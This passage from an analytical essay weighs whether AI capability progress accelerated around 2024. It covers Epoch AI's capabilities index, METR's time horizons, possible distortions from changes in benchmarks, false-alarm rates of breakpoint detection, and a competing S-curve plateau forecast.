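The three measures also aren't independent. The ECI includes most of the tests in the mathematics index. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, so these two measures largely rise together. All three lean toward mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

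On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which isn't the kind of work developers have been training them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real change.

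### Could the tests have caused the bend?

Benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills one would expect reasoning models to be best at. Sceptics suspect that this change made both the ECI and the time horizon appear to speed up. If so, the two measures wouldn't be independent evidence of faster progress.

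One way new benchmarks could distort the ECI is by separating models more sharply. In the ECI's formula, a benchmark's slope α converts score gains into capability gains. When a model's score rises from 20% to 80%, its log odds rise by 2.77, and its capability rises by 2.77/α. If the true slope is 2, the capability gain is 1.39. If the fit wrongly puts the slope at 1, the gain appears to be 2.77, and steady progress looks twice as fast as it is.

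The fit estimates each benchmark's slope with a penalty that makes the slopes smaller. With the penalty, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. Without it, they are about twice as steep. If the second ratio is right, the index overstates gains on new benchmarks by about a third relative to gains on old ones. That could explain part of an 85% speed-up, but not all. This estimate is rough because removing the penalty also changes the other numbers in the fit.

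New benchmarks could also change the mix of skills that an index measures. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year at reasoning and by 5 at everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 14 points a year, even though models aren't improving faster at either.

METR's time horizon has a similar weak point, because its tasks come from separate collections. In the older set, 66 of the 170 tasks were very short software tasks, and most of the others were much longer. To complete a long task, a model often has to get many steps in a row right. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of getting 20 in a row right rises from 36% to 54%. Long tasks can therefore separate models more sharply than short ones. METR fits a single curve to a model's results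 on all the tasks, so steady progress could look faster once models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

Short tasks made up 39% of the older task set. In the METR results that Epoch AI used, the first GPT-4 averaged 36% in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 48% in June 2024, so the best models were probably running out of short tasks at about that time. Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty is another reason to expect METR's horizon to grow unusually fast in this period.

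Other evidence weakly supports this explanation. WeirdML V2 is one benchmark with a relatively low slope, so its trend shouldn't bend under this explanation, and it didn't. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon also fell when METR turned its failures on short tasks into successes, as one would expect if short and long tasks need curves of different steepness. But the lack of a bend in WeirdML V2 also fits Epoch AI's view that developers trained their models for other kinds of work.

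Part of Epoch AI's April test is relevant to this objection, although it wasn't designed to answer it. For the mathematics index, Epoch estimated how sharply each question separates models, instead of treating a whole benchmark as one item, and still found an acceleration. An error in the slopes is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. The result isn't conclusive, because the method still assumes that every question has a curve of the same shape, and most of the benchmarks in the index are recent. The gap between o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash is also hard to explain by a change in tests over time, though a mix of tests that favours reasoning would make it larger.

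The best way to decide between the explanations would be to keep the tests fixed. METR's data suit this because METR gave each model largely the same tasks. An analyst could refit the horizons using only long tasks and models from 2023 onwards. If progress sped up, the bend should remain, but if the join between short and long tasks caused it, the bend should mostly disappear.

For the ECI, somebody would need to run models from 2023 on benchmarks from 2024 and later, then estimate the trend separately on old and new benchmarks. A real acceleration should bend both trends at about the same date. If the benchmarks caused the bend, each trend would be fairly straight, but steeper on the new benchmarks. Both estimates need models that score in the middle of the range, but GPT-4 may fail nearly all the new questions, and recent models may solve nearly all the old ones.

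### How often the method finds a bend that isn't there

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data, where they knew the true rate of progress. In a typical simulation, capabilities rise linearly until the start of 2027, then twice as fast. The difficulty of new benchmarks rises at the original rate throughout. One setup has 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. The researchers score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

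They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two lines with an unknown breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it eightfold, from half to four times the baseline, made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold acceleration was barely easier to detect than a twofold one.

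The method also raised many false alarms. When the rate of progress never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a real doubling is under way in 10% of the periods checked, and the method always detects it. 1,000 checks would then produce 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

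The simulated conditions are also easier than real ones in some ways. The benchmarks never change pace when the models do, which rules out the sceptics' explanation by assumption. In the basic case, all the models also speed up on the same day.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 capability units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so the change wouldn't have counted as an acceleration under their own rule. The high rate of false alarms is less of a worry for 2024 than for an alarm raised after three months, because one or two lucky scores are much less likely to explain a faster pace that has lasted two years.

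### An S-curve that levels off

Some researchers doubt that METR's time horizon is growing exponentially at all. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The horizon grows fastest at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. METR had also tried such a curve and found the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

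Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's ability and one for the contribution of reasoning. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. They say that a new breakthrough could start another rise, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast.

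When errors are measured in minutes, the simple S-curve fits METR's horizons much better than the exponential does, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But this comparison depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes adds 262 to the sum of squares, while an error of a factor of two on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. METR fitted its line to logarithms, which give the second error far more weight than the first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also fitted and judged the curves on the same data, whereas Epoch AI judged its curves on later results.

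They support the two-part model with a theorem about a product of k S-curves that start to level off one after another:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

The logarithm of each factor has a slope of 1 − σ(x − iα), which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as that factor levels off. The growth rate of the whole product is the sum of these slopes, so it can only fall. This simplified version can look roughly exponential for a while, but its doubling time always gets longer, so it can't produce the faster doubling seen in METR's data for 2024. The full model can, because reasoning enters as a new factor that earlier models lack.

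Later results count against both forecasts, especially the simple curve. Its inflection point lies between o3, with a horizon of 91 minutes on METR's older tasks, and GPT-5, with 137 minutes. The curve's ceiling is twice its value at that point, so it must be between 3 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, with an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. Its confidence interval starts below two hours, so this result alone is weak evidence. METR then estimated a horizon of 12 hours on its newer tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The newer tasks had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but even a ceiling 55% higher would be only about 7 hours.

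The two-part model allows more growth before the plateau. If the horizon starts at 162 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, it reaches about 6 hours by 3 July 2026. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that five months earlier, though the estimate is very uncertain and part of the difference comes from the change of tasks.

The ECI record rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November. Although the scores come from different editions of the index, an 11-point rise is hard to reconcile with the predicted plateau beginning in July. The broader idea of Ge and colleagues is harder to refute, because they would expect growth to continue if there was another breakthrough but don't define in advance what would count as one.

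### How far the speed-up is established

The ECI record rose faster after early 2024 than in the two years before, and the faster pace lasted until at least June 2026. The speedup appears when the data are fitted with a breakpoint, split by type of model, or tested on later scores, so it is unlikely to be noise. Its size is much less certain. A doubling of the pace is a reasonable central estimate, but any factor from 1.3 to 3 fits the data, and the low end becomes more likely if sharper benchmarks caused part of the speedup.

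METR's horizons and the mathematics index support an acceleration in software and mathematics, but they share too many models and kinds of task with the ECI to count as independent confirmation. These measures provide little evidence either way about work that a computer can't easily check. WeirdML V2, the one measure that shows no acceleration, also tests programming, so the speed-up may not apply to all kinds of programming.
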